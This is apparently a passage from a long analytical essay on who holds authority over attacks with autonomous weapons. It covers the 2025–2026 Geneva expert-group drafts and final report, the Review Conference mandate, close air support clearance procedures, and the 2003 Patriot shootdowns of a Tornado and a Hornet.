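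They argue that no one level suits all weapons, and that the required level should depend on the weapon and how a force uses it. They would apply the stricter levels by default, because people can't be sure how these weapons will behave. States could make exceptions only by listing them in an international agreement. For each exception, they would have to be satisfied that humans can still prevent unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong, that someone will be legally accountable, and that moral agents will make the decisions that affect people's lives. A system that shoots only at incoming rockets is an obvious candidate for an exception. A weapon searching for trucks among houses would fall under the default, so a person would have to choose the mortar truck, making the weapon semi-autonomous in American terms.

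The default is the most attractive part of the model because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control. But it also makes the model depend on an agreement that states have not managed to reach. The levels pose another problem for dividing authority, because they describe what the person does and not how much the person can see. A controller who approves the truck as a target on ten-second-old video would be at the same level as a patrol leader who approves it with a clear view from a rooftop.

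### What the Geneva drafts asked for

In 2023 the parties to the convention asked a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of a possible international instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round of talks. The text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", whose meaning was uncertain from the outset. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether using the phrase meant accepting that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target.

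The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025, draft of 18 December) states that human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law. It lists measures that states "should" take to ensure that judgement and control. States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. The people responsible for using a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects adequately, so they should limit the types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. Without human intervention, the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, for example by learning during the mission. States should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

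Much of this resembles the limits that SIPRI and the ICRC proposed. The draft is also more informative than the American directive about what people must do before activation. But "a human" in a responsible chain of command could be either the patrol leader or the distant commander, and the draft does not require that person to have current information about the target area. A separate part calls for training, testing and measures against automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), all of which would help both near and distant operators.

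Under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" apparently allows a battalion to comply by giving the weapon a timer that destroys it after an hour. Nobody would then hold abort authority, and the patrol would be unable to stop the attack when the family approached the truck.

Campaigners had other complaints about the draft, which the Chair explained to observers at an online meeting on 28 January (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft called for such control but did not prohibit weapons that make it impossible. Human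 Rights Watch also wanted to restore a deleted passage requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. That passage came closer than anything left in the draft to specifying what a user must know about the weapon.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text, dated 5 June 2026, and a draft final report circulated on 7 July. The ICRC judged in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the July draft reflected areas where states had converged. By the last session, which opened on 31 August, the remaining disagreement over human control was largely about where to put the word "human".

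### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"

During that session the Chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". In debating the word order, delegations were arguing about when a person has to act. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record, contains the debate.

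Israel supported the change. Its delegate argued that treating "human judgment and control" as a single concept suggests that a person must control the weapon continuously while it operates. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also supported the change. It argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls a force may need, and that the critical requirement is that people use their judgement to apply the law.

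On the other side, Portugal had maintained that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended linking "human" to both "judgement" and "control". A boundary programmed into the weapon is a control that keeps it out of the next village, but it can't detect a handcart on the road. If a force may count such boundaries as the control and the commander's decision at noon as the judgement, it can satisfy the phrase without anyone watching the road.

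Singapore objected to a proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person probably can't intervene meaningfully. This is a strong argument against requiring the same supervision for every weapon, but a weak one against supervising a weapon that circles over a village for an hour, because a controller might have ample time to step in. A rule could require continued supervision only where it is feasible, much as Article 57 does for precautions.

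The ICRC took a middle position. It told delegates that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It considered the listed measures a required minimum. Canada disagreed, arguing that the measures should depend on context, were not existing obligations, and did not all have to be applied together. This dispute affects whether the battalion must limit the weapon's area, duration and targets every time, or may decide that a good video feed makes some of those limits unnecessary.

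Bangladesh came closest to addressing distance. The Chair's wording allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh warned that this should not let human involvement become merely remote or procedural. It argued that human judgement had to remain meaningful in relation to the circumstances in which force is applied. That could count against a commander who approves a search area from 300 kilometres away and then gives it no further attention, but it would not necessarily exclude a distant controller with good information and the means to stop the weapon.

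### What the group adopted in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday, 4 September 2026, according to the Chair in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the session ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates can be right, because the Chair had proposed stopping the clock that Friday so that delegates could finish in the evening.

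According to the Chair, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict. It also sets out how people exercise them and what measures are relevant. The wording that Israel and Britain preferred thus appears to have replaced the earlier drafts' "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The report adds measures to reduce risk during the weapon's life cycle and provisions on responsibility and accountability. Nothing in the Chair's account suggests that the report assigns judgement to a particular rank or position, or sets a standard for how recent that person's information must be.

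The report is weaker than the drafts in several ways. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version omits design and development, ethical considerations, and any reference to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In the Chair's summary, it still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. In an earlier session, transcribed by the United Nations, he said he had changed the draft to ensure that the weapon's effects can be understood, because a text can hardly ensure that someone does understand them. The change is sensible, but an engineer's ability to understand the weapon does not help a patrol leader who activates it after a ten-minute briefing.

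The report also contains a working description of the weapons it covers. Before its adoption, the Chair stated for the record that the description turns on what a system can do, not what it was designed to do, according to another United Nations transcript. On that reading, Anduril's Altius would seem to fit the Geneva description even when its operator makes every final decision, although using it that way makes it semi-autonomous in American terms. The same drone could therefore need "control and human judgment" under the Geneva report but not need the Pentagon's senior review.

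The Chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" selected by people must be one that those planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A weapon that picks its own targets from a general class remains within the description. This helps with the tanks that scatter before the drone swarm arrives, since people did identify that formation, but it doesn't settle how long the tanks remain the same group after they scatter.

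None of this binds states as a treaty would, and France reminded delegates that they had no mandate to negotiate one. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations, and that provisions containing "must" reflect only duties a state already has. It also declared that "control and human judgment" should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye has a good case under existing law, and even the ICRC accepts that people can make some judgements in advance. But even if constant direct control isn't required, a single decision at activation may not be enough. The commander could check the village every ten minutes, or give the patrol the means to stop the weapon, without anyone steering it continuously.

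### Why states could not agree to negotiate a treaty

The report went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of Saturday the 21st. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's members. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

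Supporters of binding rules argue that without them, each state will interpret human control for itself, and armies will build their practices around autonomous weapons before any common standard exists. Austria warned in September of a myriad of national approaches. It also argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the outstanding issues. Although the number of supporters has grown, a majority can't adopt a protocol if one party objects.

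Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Some delegations would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cited Swiss public broadcasting.

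Under the resulting mandate, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, A News reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and pointed out that a binding instrument remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. It noted that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before to support a call for negotiations. Those votes show how isolated the opponents are, though the 163 governments may not agree on what a treaty should contain.

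The American and Russian governments hold that existing law is sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control is important for compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of control. This flexibility has some merit, because a navy and an infantry battalion could hardly use the same procedure. But a treaty could still set a minimum by obliging every state to name someone able to stop each weapon, while leaving the choice of person to its armed forces.

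For the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) again recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would settle some cases regardless of who is in control. In the village, no one could activate a weapon to search for the mortar crew, however good their view. If states also limited other autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, as the ICRC wants, the weapon might be allowed to search for the mortar, but not for farm trucks that are targets only while carrying a mortar.

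These prohibitions would restrict armies even on a stretch of front where only soldiers are present, and where commanders may see an autonomous weapon as more precise than artillery. The case for accepting that restriction is strongest where the status of a person or vehicle can change faster than anyone can reconsider the attack. But the bans would not settle who has authority over the weapons still allowed. If the battalion may still send a weapon after the mortar, it would have to decide whether the patrol leader, the controller or the commander activates it, and which of them can call it off.

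Before late 2028, when the mandate for the talks runs out, no new treaty is likely to specify what form human control must take. Until then, each state decides that for itself within existing law, which is broadly what Russia asked for.

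## How close air support divides authority over an attack

The law and the Geneva report don't specify who in a battalion may approve an attack on the village, so the battalion must work that out. Soldiers and pilots have had a working answer for decades in close air support, where aircraft attack an enemy so near to friendly troops that the aircraft and the troops must coordinate every mission in detail. The patrol has no bombs, but it knows who is lying in the ditch, while a pilot over the village may have little idea even with excellent cameras. Someone has to combine what the two know before the pilot releases a weapon, and armed forces have written rules specifying who does this.

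American doctrine took roughly its present form with the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Close Air Support (CAS)* (2003), which defined the controller's job and detailed three procedures for clearing attacks, Types 1, 2 and 3. A 2014 edition refined these procedures, and American pilots were still using them in 2020. Some details may have changed since 2014. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, lists a manual on close air support, but only people with a military access card can open the manual online.

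### Who holds what

The decision to attack belongs to the supported commander, the ground commander for whom the aircraft are flying. Under American joint doctrine, this commander has authority and responsibility for any weapon used in his or her area. In the village, that would be the commander 300 kilometres away, unless he or she had passed the decision down. The doctrine encourages passing it down, so that the lowest-level commander whom the aircraft are supporting can authorise an attack within limits set from above. The US Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations*, a handout for officers in training, makes this the default unless a higher commander specifically keeps the decision. Deveraux makes a similar case for autonomous weapons.

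The commander delegates release authority for a specific engagement to the controller, whom Americans call a joint terminal attack controller. Pilots should treat what the controller tells them about the commander's intentions and approval as if it came from the commander. The controller can also refuse to authorize release. A commander may want the mortar truck destroyed at once, but the pilot should not drop a bomb until the controller is satisfied that the aircraft is about to attack the right truck.

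An observer reports or marks targets but may not clear an air attack. Scouts, drones and the crews of other aircraft can all serve as observers. *ATP-3.3.2.2* (2022), a NATO standard, describes the forward observer as someone with the leading troops who can call for and correct supporting fire but is not qualified to control air attacks. In the village, the patrol leader is at most an observer, so the person closest to the target supplies information and someone else decides what to do with it.

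The aircrew deliver the weapon. They receive a standard nine-line briefing, which covers the target's description and location and the position of the nearest friendly troops, and they treat it as an order. They must read back the target's elevation and location and any restrictions on the attack. The US Marine Corps attributes this rule to mishaps involving controllers and to the spread of long-range precision weapons, which one wrong digit can send to the wrong house.

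Before every attack, the controller and the crew must also confirm that they mean the same target, a step soldiers call correlation. In the village, the pilot might describe two trucks beside a white wall and ask which one has the mortar. The attack therefore requires both people to agree, even though the briefing counts as an order.

The ground commander remains responsible for the result, provided that the crew passed on everything relevant they knew and had the correct target. A pilot who noticed children on a roof and kept quiet would not meet the first condition. This military rule determines who answers for an attack, and it can't cancel anyone's duties under Article 57. The children's presence doesn't by itself make the attack unlawful. But if the pilot realises that the expected harm to them would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and can still hold the bomb back,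 the pilot must do so, even if the commander has accepted that harm.

Close air support separates the different powers that "control" can refer to fairly clearly. Many people can nominate a target, including the pilot. Brady, an American A-10 pilot who wrote about these procedures in 2020, describes crews who nominate a target to the controller and then receive the same target back with permission to attack it. This exchange can be useful if the controller knows something the crew doesn't, such as that another patrol has just moved into the building next door. Otherwise, it mostly causes delay.

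### Why the controller needs a certificate

A pilot usually can't see the controller on the radio and may never have met them. The commander may not know the controller well either, especially when units from several countries work together. Certification lets both rely on the controller's training without having seen them work. According to the US Marine Corps, qualified controllers are recognized throughout the Department of Defense and in NATO countries. Marine ground officers and senior enlisted marines must pass a course before they can serve as controllers.

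After passing, controllers must keep in practice. If an aircraft's first attack fails and it immediately tries again, *ATP-3.3.2.2* lets the controller count the repeat towards staying current, but only one such repeat.

A certificate is evidence of a controller's skill, but not of how well the controller can see the village today. A controller with a frozen video feed can hold the same certificate as one on a rooftop overlooking the yard. Joint doctrine handles visibility separately, through the choice between Type 1, 2 and 3 control and rules about where the information comes from. A certification scheme for autonomous weapons that left out those rules would produce trained operators who might still be looking at the wrong thing.

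Often nobody near the target is certified, as with our patrol. Usually a controller elsewhere then clears the attack using what the patrol reports. But the commander can apparently also give release authority to someone without a certificate. The US Marine Corps uses the broader term "terminal controller" for whoever is directing the aircraft with release authority from the ground commander, and notes that this person is not necessarily a certified controller. So release authority comes from the commander, although the person who holds it is normally certified.

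A training handout is weak evidence for a general rule, and allied forces may be stricter. Still, the effects of relying on a patrol leader instead of a trained controller are fairly clear. A patrol leader under mortar fire might describe the wrong truck or forget to say where the patrol is. The pilot would have to ask for facts that a trained controller would give unprompted. The commander who chose to rely on the patrol leader would have to answer for that choice as well as for the attack.

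### Type 1: watching the aircraft and the target

In Type 1 control, the controller must see both the target and the attacking aircraft, and clears each attack separately. A trained controller can use the aircraft's position and the direction of its nose to predict roughly where an unguided bomb will land, in time to stop the attack if that is the wrong place. The controller therefore waits until the aircraft has finished turning towards the target before saying "cleared hot", which permits the crew to release a weapon on that pass.

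Type 1 control works well when the controller has doubts about the aircraft or shares little language with a foreign crew, because it doesn't depend much on what the crew say. It works badly with bombs that steer themselves by satellite navigation. These bombs fly to the coordinates someone entered, wherever the aircraft was pointing, so watching the aircraft reveals little about where they will go. Joint doctrine advises against using Type 1 with them.

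That exception also matters for weapons without pilots, because seeing a weapon helps a near operator only if its movements show what it is about to hit. The patrol could watch a loitering weapon circle over the village for half an hour without learning which truck it would attack.

### Type 2: clearing each attack on someone else's information

Type 2 also requires a separate "cleared hot" for each attack, but the controller cannot see the target, the aircraft when it releases its weapon, or both. This is common at night, in bad weather, or when the aircraft attacks from high up or far away. The controller must then get accurate, real-time information about the target from someone or something that can observe it.

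A controller can therefore hold release authority over an attack on a village he or she has never seen. Joint doctrine allows this with safeguards. The controller must consider how old and how accurate the information is. If the information comes from a single remote source, the commander's staff should also check that the target is valid. This takes longer but reduces the chance that one observer's mistake carries through to the attack.

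The controller also decides, separately from the type of control, whether the crew must find the target or may release a weapon on coordinates alone. In the second case, nobody in the aircraft has to see the target, so any target location error (the gap between the given coordinates and the target's true position) will go uncorrected. If the mortar truck has moved across the yard, a crew who must find it might notice that it is no longer at the coordinates.

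### Type 3: clearing several attacks at once

In Type 3, the controller gives one permission that covers several attacks. The controller first sets limits, such as a period, an area or a set of targets. The crew read the limits back, the controller says "cleared to engage", and the crew may start attacks within those limits without asking again. They report when they begin and finish, but need not report in between unless the controller wants them to. The US Marine Corps calls this a "blanket" clearance.

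The controller must still see the target or have real-time information about it at the start, and must keep monitoring the engagement by whatever means are available. The limits look much like those that SIPRI and the ICRC proposed for autonomous weapons. The main difficulty in giving a machine the same permission is that a pilot working within these limits still looks at each target and judges it.

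### The words, and who can stop an attack

The clearance calls are short and fixed because people say them over bad radios during a fight. Controllers say "cleared" only when they want a weapon released. "Continue" tells the pilot to keep flying the approach without permission to release anything, and "continue dry" approves a pass without releasing a weapon, for training or a show of force. If controllers also used "cleared" to let an aircraft enter an area, a pilot who heard only half the sentence might drop a bomb.

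The controller keeps abort authority under all three types, and exercises it by saying "abort". The US Marine Corps requires controllers to abort if someone has not understood part of the briefing, if the situation becomes unsafe, if the conditions for clearance are not met, or if events on the ground mean the attack has to start over. A controller who doubts that the pilot heard the restrictions correctly must therefore stop the attack, and doesn't have to prove that something has gone wrong.

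A similar rule covers changes in the type of control. If a controller wants to switch types after the crew have announced that they are starting their final approach, or under Type 3 that they are commencing the engagement, the controller should abort the attack and brief them again. Otherwise the pilot might act on a broader permission than the controller thinks is in force.

Abort authority is much weaker once the weapon has left the aircraft. Bombs and missiles in close air support usually take less than 30 seconds to arrive. Crews can divert some guided weapons to another point, but only very early in the flight. The commander must have authorised this in advance, and the controller must have explicitly approved the alternative point, because "silence is not consent". Under joint doctrine, diverting a weapon is a last resort, and staff should not present it to decision makers as a viable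 way to reduce harm to civilians.

Planners should remember this limit whenever someone defends a risky attack on the grounds that a human can still call it off. A controller in the village needs to learn about the family with the handcart before release.

### How a commander chooses the type

The supported commander and staff choose the type of control through a tactical risk assessment, which they revise throughout the operation. They consider the training and reliability of the people involved, the threats to troops and aircraft, and the available weapons. Much of the assessment concerns how recent their information is, what they don't know, and how much they trust their picture of where friendly troops, civilians and the enemy are. They also consider whether the target is moving, whether anyone can mark it, and how hard it will be for the crew to recognise.

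The controller may recommend a type, or choose it if the commander has delegated that decision. Senior commanders can forbid some types, but under joint doctrine they should preferably give guidance and let the lowest-level supported commander decide. A patrol's situation may change several times in an hour, so a type chosen hours earlier by a distant headquarters would probably be wrong.

American sources disagree about how the types relate to risk. Under joint doctrine, commanders should not associate particular types with specific levels of risk. Type 2 control with satellite navigation and digital targeting may protect the patrol better than Type 1 control by someone looking into the sun. The US Marine Corps, however, ranks Type 1 as the "most restrictive" and Type 3 as the "least restrictive", and ties "cleared to engage" to a finding that the risk of fratricide (killing one's own side)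 is low.

The two positions are partly compatible, because a restrictive procedure isn't always safe. Type 1 may demand the most of a controller and still be a bad choice for a satellite-guided bomb. But the positions differ on troops under fire, which the handout lists among its examples for Type 1 and joint doctrine lists among its examples for Type 2. Joint doctrine also says that troops being under fire does not dictate any particular type. The handout cites a 2005 edition of the joint manual, so it may reflect older teaching.

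Joint doctrine has the better argument, because the risk in the village depends on who can see the truck, the houses and the patrol, and on how recent their information is. A staff that thinks of Type 1 as the safe option may stop checking these things once it has chosen Type 1. Still, the ranking has some practical value for a young officer with a minute to decide, since close control is a sensible default when the officer doesn't know enough to judge the risk.

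### Danger close

An attack is "danger close" if the weapon will land within the distance at which it has a 0.1 percent chance of incapacitating a friendly soldier. That distance differs between weapons, so whether the patrol is inside it at 800 metres depends on what the aircraft carries. The 0.1 percent figure is an estimate, and trees, buildings, slopes and the way the aircraft delivers the weapon can make the real danger considerably larger or smaller.

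The supported commander can still attack inside that distance, but must accept responsibility for the risk to friendly troops by passing his or her initials to the aircraft through the controller. Everyone on the radio net then knows, before the bomb falls, who has accepted what risk. A promise that "a human is in the loop" doesn't identify the person responsible or the risk they have accepted.

The procedure has weaknesses. People under pressure can give their initials out of habit, and the commander accepts the risk on behalf of others. In the village, a commander 300 kilometres away would give initials for a bomb that might wound people in the ditch. The patrol leader may be able to judge the danger much better than the commander, so a careful commander would ask for the patrol leader's view first.

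Danger close also concerns only friendly troops. A family in the house beside the mortar truck does not make the attack danger close, even though the house may be a few metres from the impact. For civilians, American forces use a different process, in which a certified analyst prepares a formal estimate of the expected damage and a commander at the level set by the rules of engagement approves it. Direct-fire aircraft weapons with a calibre of up to 105 millimetres don't need this estimate, but the law of armed conflict still applies to them.

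Joint doctrine also gives planners and controllers questions to work through, including whether they can positively identify the target, how many civilians the attack might injure or kill, and whether a different weapon would spare them. They must also consider whether the harm would be excessive and whether the rules require them to refer the decision to a higher commander. These questions are more thorough than the danger close procedure of giving initials over the radio, but they don't include a fixed threshold, such as a one-in-a-thousand risk, at which a named person must accept responsibility for the risk. That requirement is the best feature of danger close, and a force using autonomous weapons could extend it to civilians.

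### A convoy 40 kilometres from friendly troops

Brady thinks that American and NATO forces use these procedures far too often. He opens with a case based on a real strike during Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State. An aircrew had found a column of vehicles, which he describes as a legitimate target, 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. Even so, people on the ground hundreds of kilometres from the convoy controlled the strike by satellite radio under Type 2. The crew were to drop single bombs 30 seconds apart and wait for clearance on the final approach.

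Brady argues that close control has two purposes: to avoid hitting one's own side and to fit air attacks into the ground commander's plan. With no friendly forces within 40 kilometres, the first no longer applied. He also points out that pilots can often find the target and aim the weapon themselves, while most artillery crews fire at a place someone else has found. Making pilots wait for instructions wastes that ability, and Brady fears the habit would be disastrously slow against an equally strong enemy.

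Brady traces part of the problem to how doctrine divides air attacks on land forces. The US Air Force's *AFDP 3-03, Counterland Operations* splits them into close air support and air interdiction. Interdiction takes place far enough from friendly troops that it needs little coordination with them, and crews can use their weapons without a controller's clearance. In close air support, as he describes it, the crew have no release authority.

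The division of authority tends to follow the fire support coordination line. Brady says forces in practice treat this line as the border between the two kinds of mission, although officially it only marks where different requirements for coordinating attacks apply. Crews look for targets and attack them beyond the line but wait for a controller on the near side, so its position determines how much authority a pilot has. During the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, the US Army often placed it more than 100 kilometres ahead of its troops. In more recent exercises, it has been about 30 to 40 kilometres ahead, which still leaves a broad strip where crews must ask before each attack even though a bomb is very unlikely to hit a friendly soldier.

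Brady recommends that ground commanders grant wider permission in that strip, mostly using tools that already exist. They could agree on attacks in advance and use Type 3, or mark out areas where crews may attack within set restrictions. He also recommends a second line, which the Marine Corps already uses, to show where the danger to friendly troops becomes low. If a target appeared outside the agreed areas, or the troops moved, the controller would go back to clearing attacks individually.

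He argues persuasively that authority should depend on the actual danger to friendly troops, and that a line drawn on a map for other reasons is a poor measure of that danger. The same objection applies to sorting operators by distance alone.

But a strike that poses little risk to friendly troops can still endanger civilians. Brady mentions civilians once, when he explains that a ground commander may care how a strike affects them, but he defines the areas for wider permission by the risk of fratricide and the need to coordinate fire. The vehicles on the road might belong to Islamic State or to families fleeing from it. Joint doctrine treats failure to identify the target as the main cause of civilian harm in close air support, and this danger doesn't fall as friendly troops get farther away. It may even rise, because forty kilometres from the front no patrol is close enough to notice signs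 of civilians, such as a handcart.

The controller on the satellite radio may not have protected anyone. If that person saw only what the crew reported, the extra approval added delay and perhaps some false confidence. The approval would have been valuable if the controller had known something the crew could not, for instance if a drone had followed the convoy since morning and had shown fighters loading it. So a commander should judge the danger to troops and the danger to civilians separately, and give crews wide permission only where both are low. Brady's restricted areas could work this way if the commander left roads that refugees use out of them.

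Brady's worry about speed also matters only where aircraft can reach the fight. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that dense air defences have kept close air support off the battlefield in Ukraine, because it requires at least local control of the air. An army in that kind of war could give its pilots all the freedom Brady wants and still be unable to get aircraft over the village. It may send uncrewed weapons instead, but then it has to divide authority without the pilot, who makes the last check in close air support.

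### The village under each type

Suppose a piloted jet arrives over the village instead of the loitering weapon. The mortar truck is next to the farm truck in the yard by the white wall.

Type 1 is impossible at first. The controller at battalion headquarters can see the truck on video but can't see the jet. The patrol leader may see the jet, but the first row of houses hides the truck, and the leader is not a certified controller. To use Type 1, the battalion would have to get a certified controller onto a rooftop with a clear view of the yard and the sky. That controller could then compare the jet's approach with the positions of the truck and the patrol. But the patrol would be under fire until the controller got there, and the jet would need a weapon whose path the controller could predict from the roof.

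Type 2 suits the scene better. The patrol leader reports where the mortar is firing from, the controller picks out the truck on the screen, and the pilot describes both trucks until the pilot and controller agree on which one to attack. The video is ten seconds old, so it may not count as real-time information. If the truck drives off, the controller should withhold clearance unless the pilot can follow it live.

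The family with the handcart is the harder problem because only the patrol can see them, and the patrol leader can't speak for the commander or clear the attack. The patrol has to warn the controller, who then has to warn the pilot. The bomb lands in under 30 seconds, so a warning sent after release will probably come too late. A careful controller would therefore keep the patrol on the radio and ask about the road just before saying "cleared hot".

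In the case of the three mortar trucks, only the third is beside an occupied house. Under Type 3, the controller could let the pilot attack trucks carrying mortars along the northern edge of the village for half an hour, but exclude any truck beside a building. After "cleared to engage", the pilot could destroy the two trucks in the fields without asking again. The pilot would have to report the third truck, and the commander would decide whether to attack it, using the lawyer's advice and any further information from the patrol about the people in the house.

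The controller would also have to keep watching after giving the clearance. If a market opened by the road 15 minutes into the half-hour clearance, the pilot might notice the crowd from the air, or might miss it while looking for the next mortar. The controller would need to abort any attack that could be expected to do excessive harm to the crowd, even though the clearance had not expired.

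## How air defence crews delegate engagement to machines

A pilot working under Type 3 control still looks at each target before attacking it, but air defence crews can leave that step to a machine. For decades they have had systems that, once switched on, pick out incoming aircraft and missiles and fire at them without a human decision for each shot. Crews need these systems because a missile can arrive before anyone has time to approve a response. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces operate air defence systems. There is therefore a long record of how permission given in advance works and how it goes wrong.

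### Hold, tight and free

Commanders use a standing order called a weapons control status to tell air defence crews what they may engage without asking. The American Mind essay *Machines Under Command*, which proposes using the same orders for autonomous weapons, defines the three statuses. Under "weapons hold", crews may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

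The difference between weapons tight and weapons free matters most when a crew can't identify an aircraft. Suppose one approaches a battery and doesn't answer an electronic challenge. Under weapons tight, the crew should not fire until they know more. Under weapons free, they may shoot it down, so the people in the aircraft bear the risk of a mistake. A commander can reasonably order weapons free only where friendly and civilian aircraft are absent or easy to recognise. The legal duty to verify targets applies whatever the status.

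The commander chooses a weapons control status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and can give different units different statuses. A battery beside a busy friendly airfield might be on "weapons hold" while another, facing the enemy, is on "weapons tight".

The status determines what a crew may attack, while the mode in which the crew runs the system determines whether a person or a computer decides on each shot. Patriot, a US Army missile system, and Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy ships, both have automatic modes for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) classes them as human-supervised autonomous weapons. Operators can override them and quickly return to manual control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Phalanx, a rapid-firing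 gun that protects ships at close range, works similarly. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an operator facing too many incoming missiles can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them.

In manual mode under weapons free, a crew can fire at an unidentified aircraft without asking permission, but a person still decides on each shot. In automatic mode under weapons tight, the software's criteria replace the crew's judgement about what is hostile, so the identification is only as good as those criteria. Automatic mode is compatible with weapons hold only if the machine is limited to self-defence, as when Phalanx fires at a missile about to hit the ship.

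Crews also commonly use an arrangement between manual and automatic, in which the computer classifies the target and a person approves the launch. In both Patriot shootings of 2003, a person approved the launch.

### The Tornado: a crew cut off from the wider picture

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The Patriot battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar display marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery.

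The crew's only quick check was an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They sent the challenge and got no answer. The rules of engagement let the battery fire in self-defence without further approval, and the crew had about a minute to decide.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the many causes found by the British board of inquiry. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted challenges, but nobody had loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also far too broad. They covered the many types available worldwide instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq,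 and the Tornado met them as it came in to land.

The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The most useful check was therefore to keep watching, but that was hard to do with a missile apparently seconds away, and the crew's training discouraged it.

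The battery also lacked most of the information its battalion had. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was acting alone. Although the crew were close to the danger, they knew the target only as a symbol. The board thought that a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

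According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The British board also accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules themselves among the causes.

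### The Hornet: the same mistake in three places

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the units were in contact with one another. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence headquarters, the Information Coordination Center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and judged that the apparent missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. The headquarters then ordered the launch of two Patriot missiles.

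According to the official summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". They were all detecting the same object, but agreement between Patriot radars was weak evidence that it was a missile, because Patriot radars are prone to the same error. A report from the jet's own controllers, or from a different kind of sensor, would have been stronger evidence than another battery's agreement.

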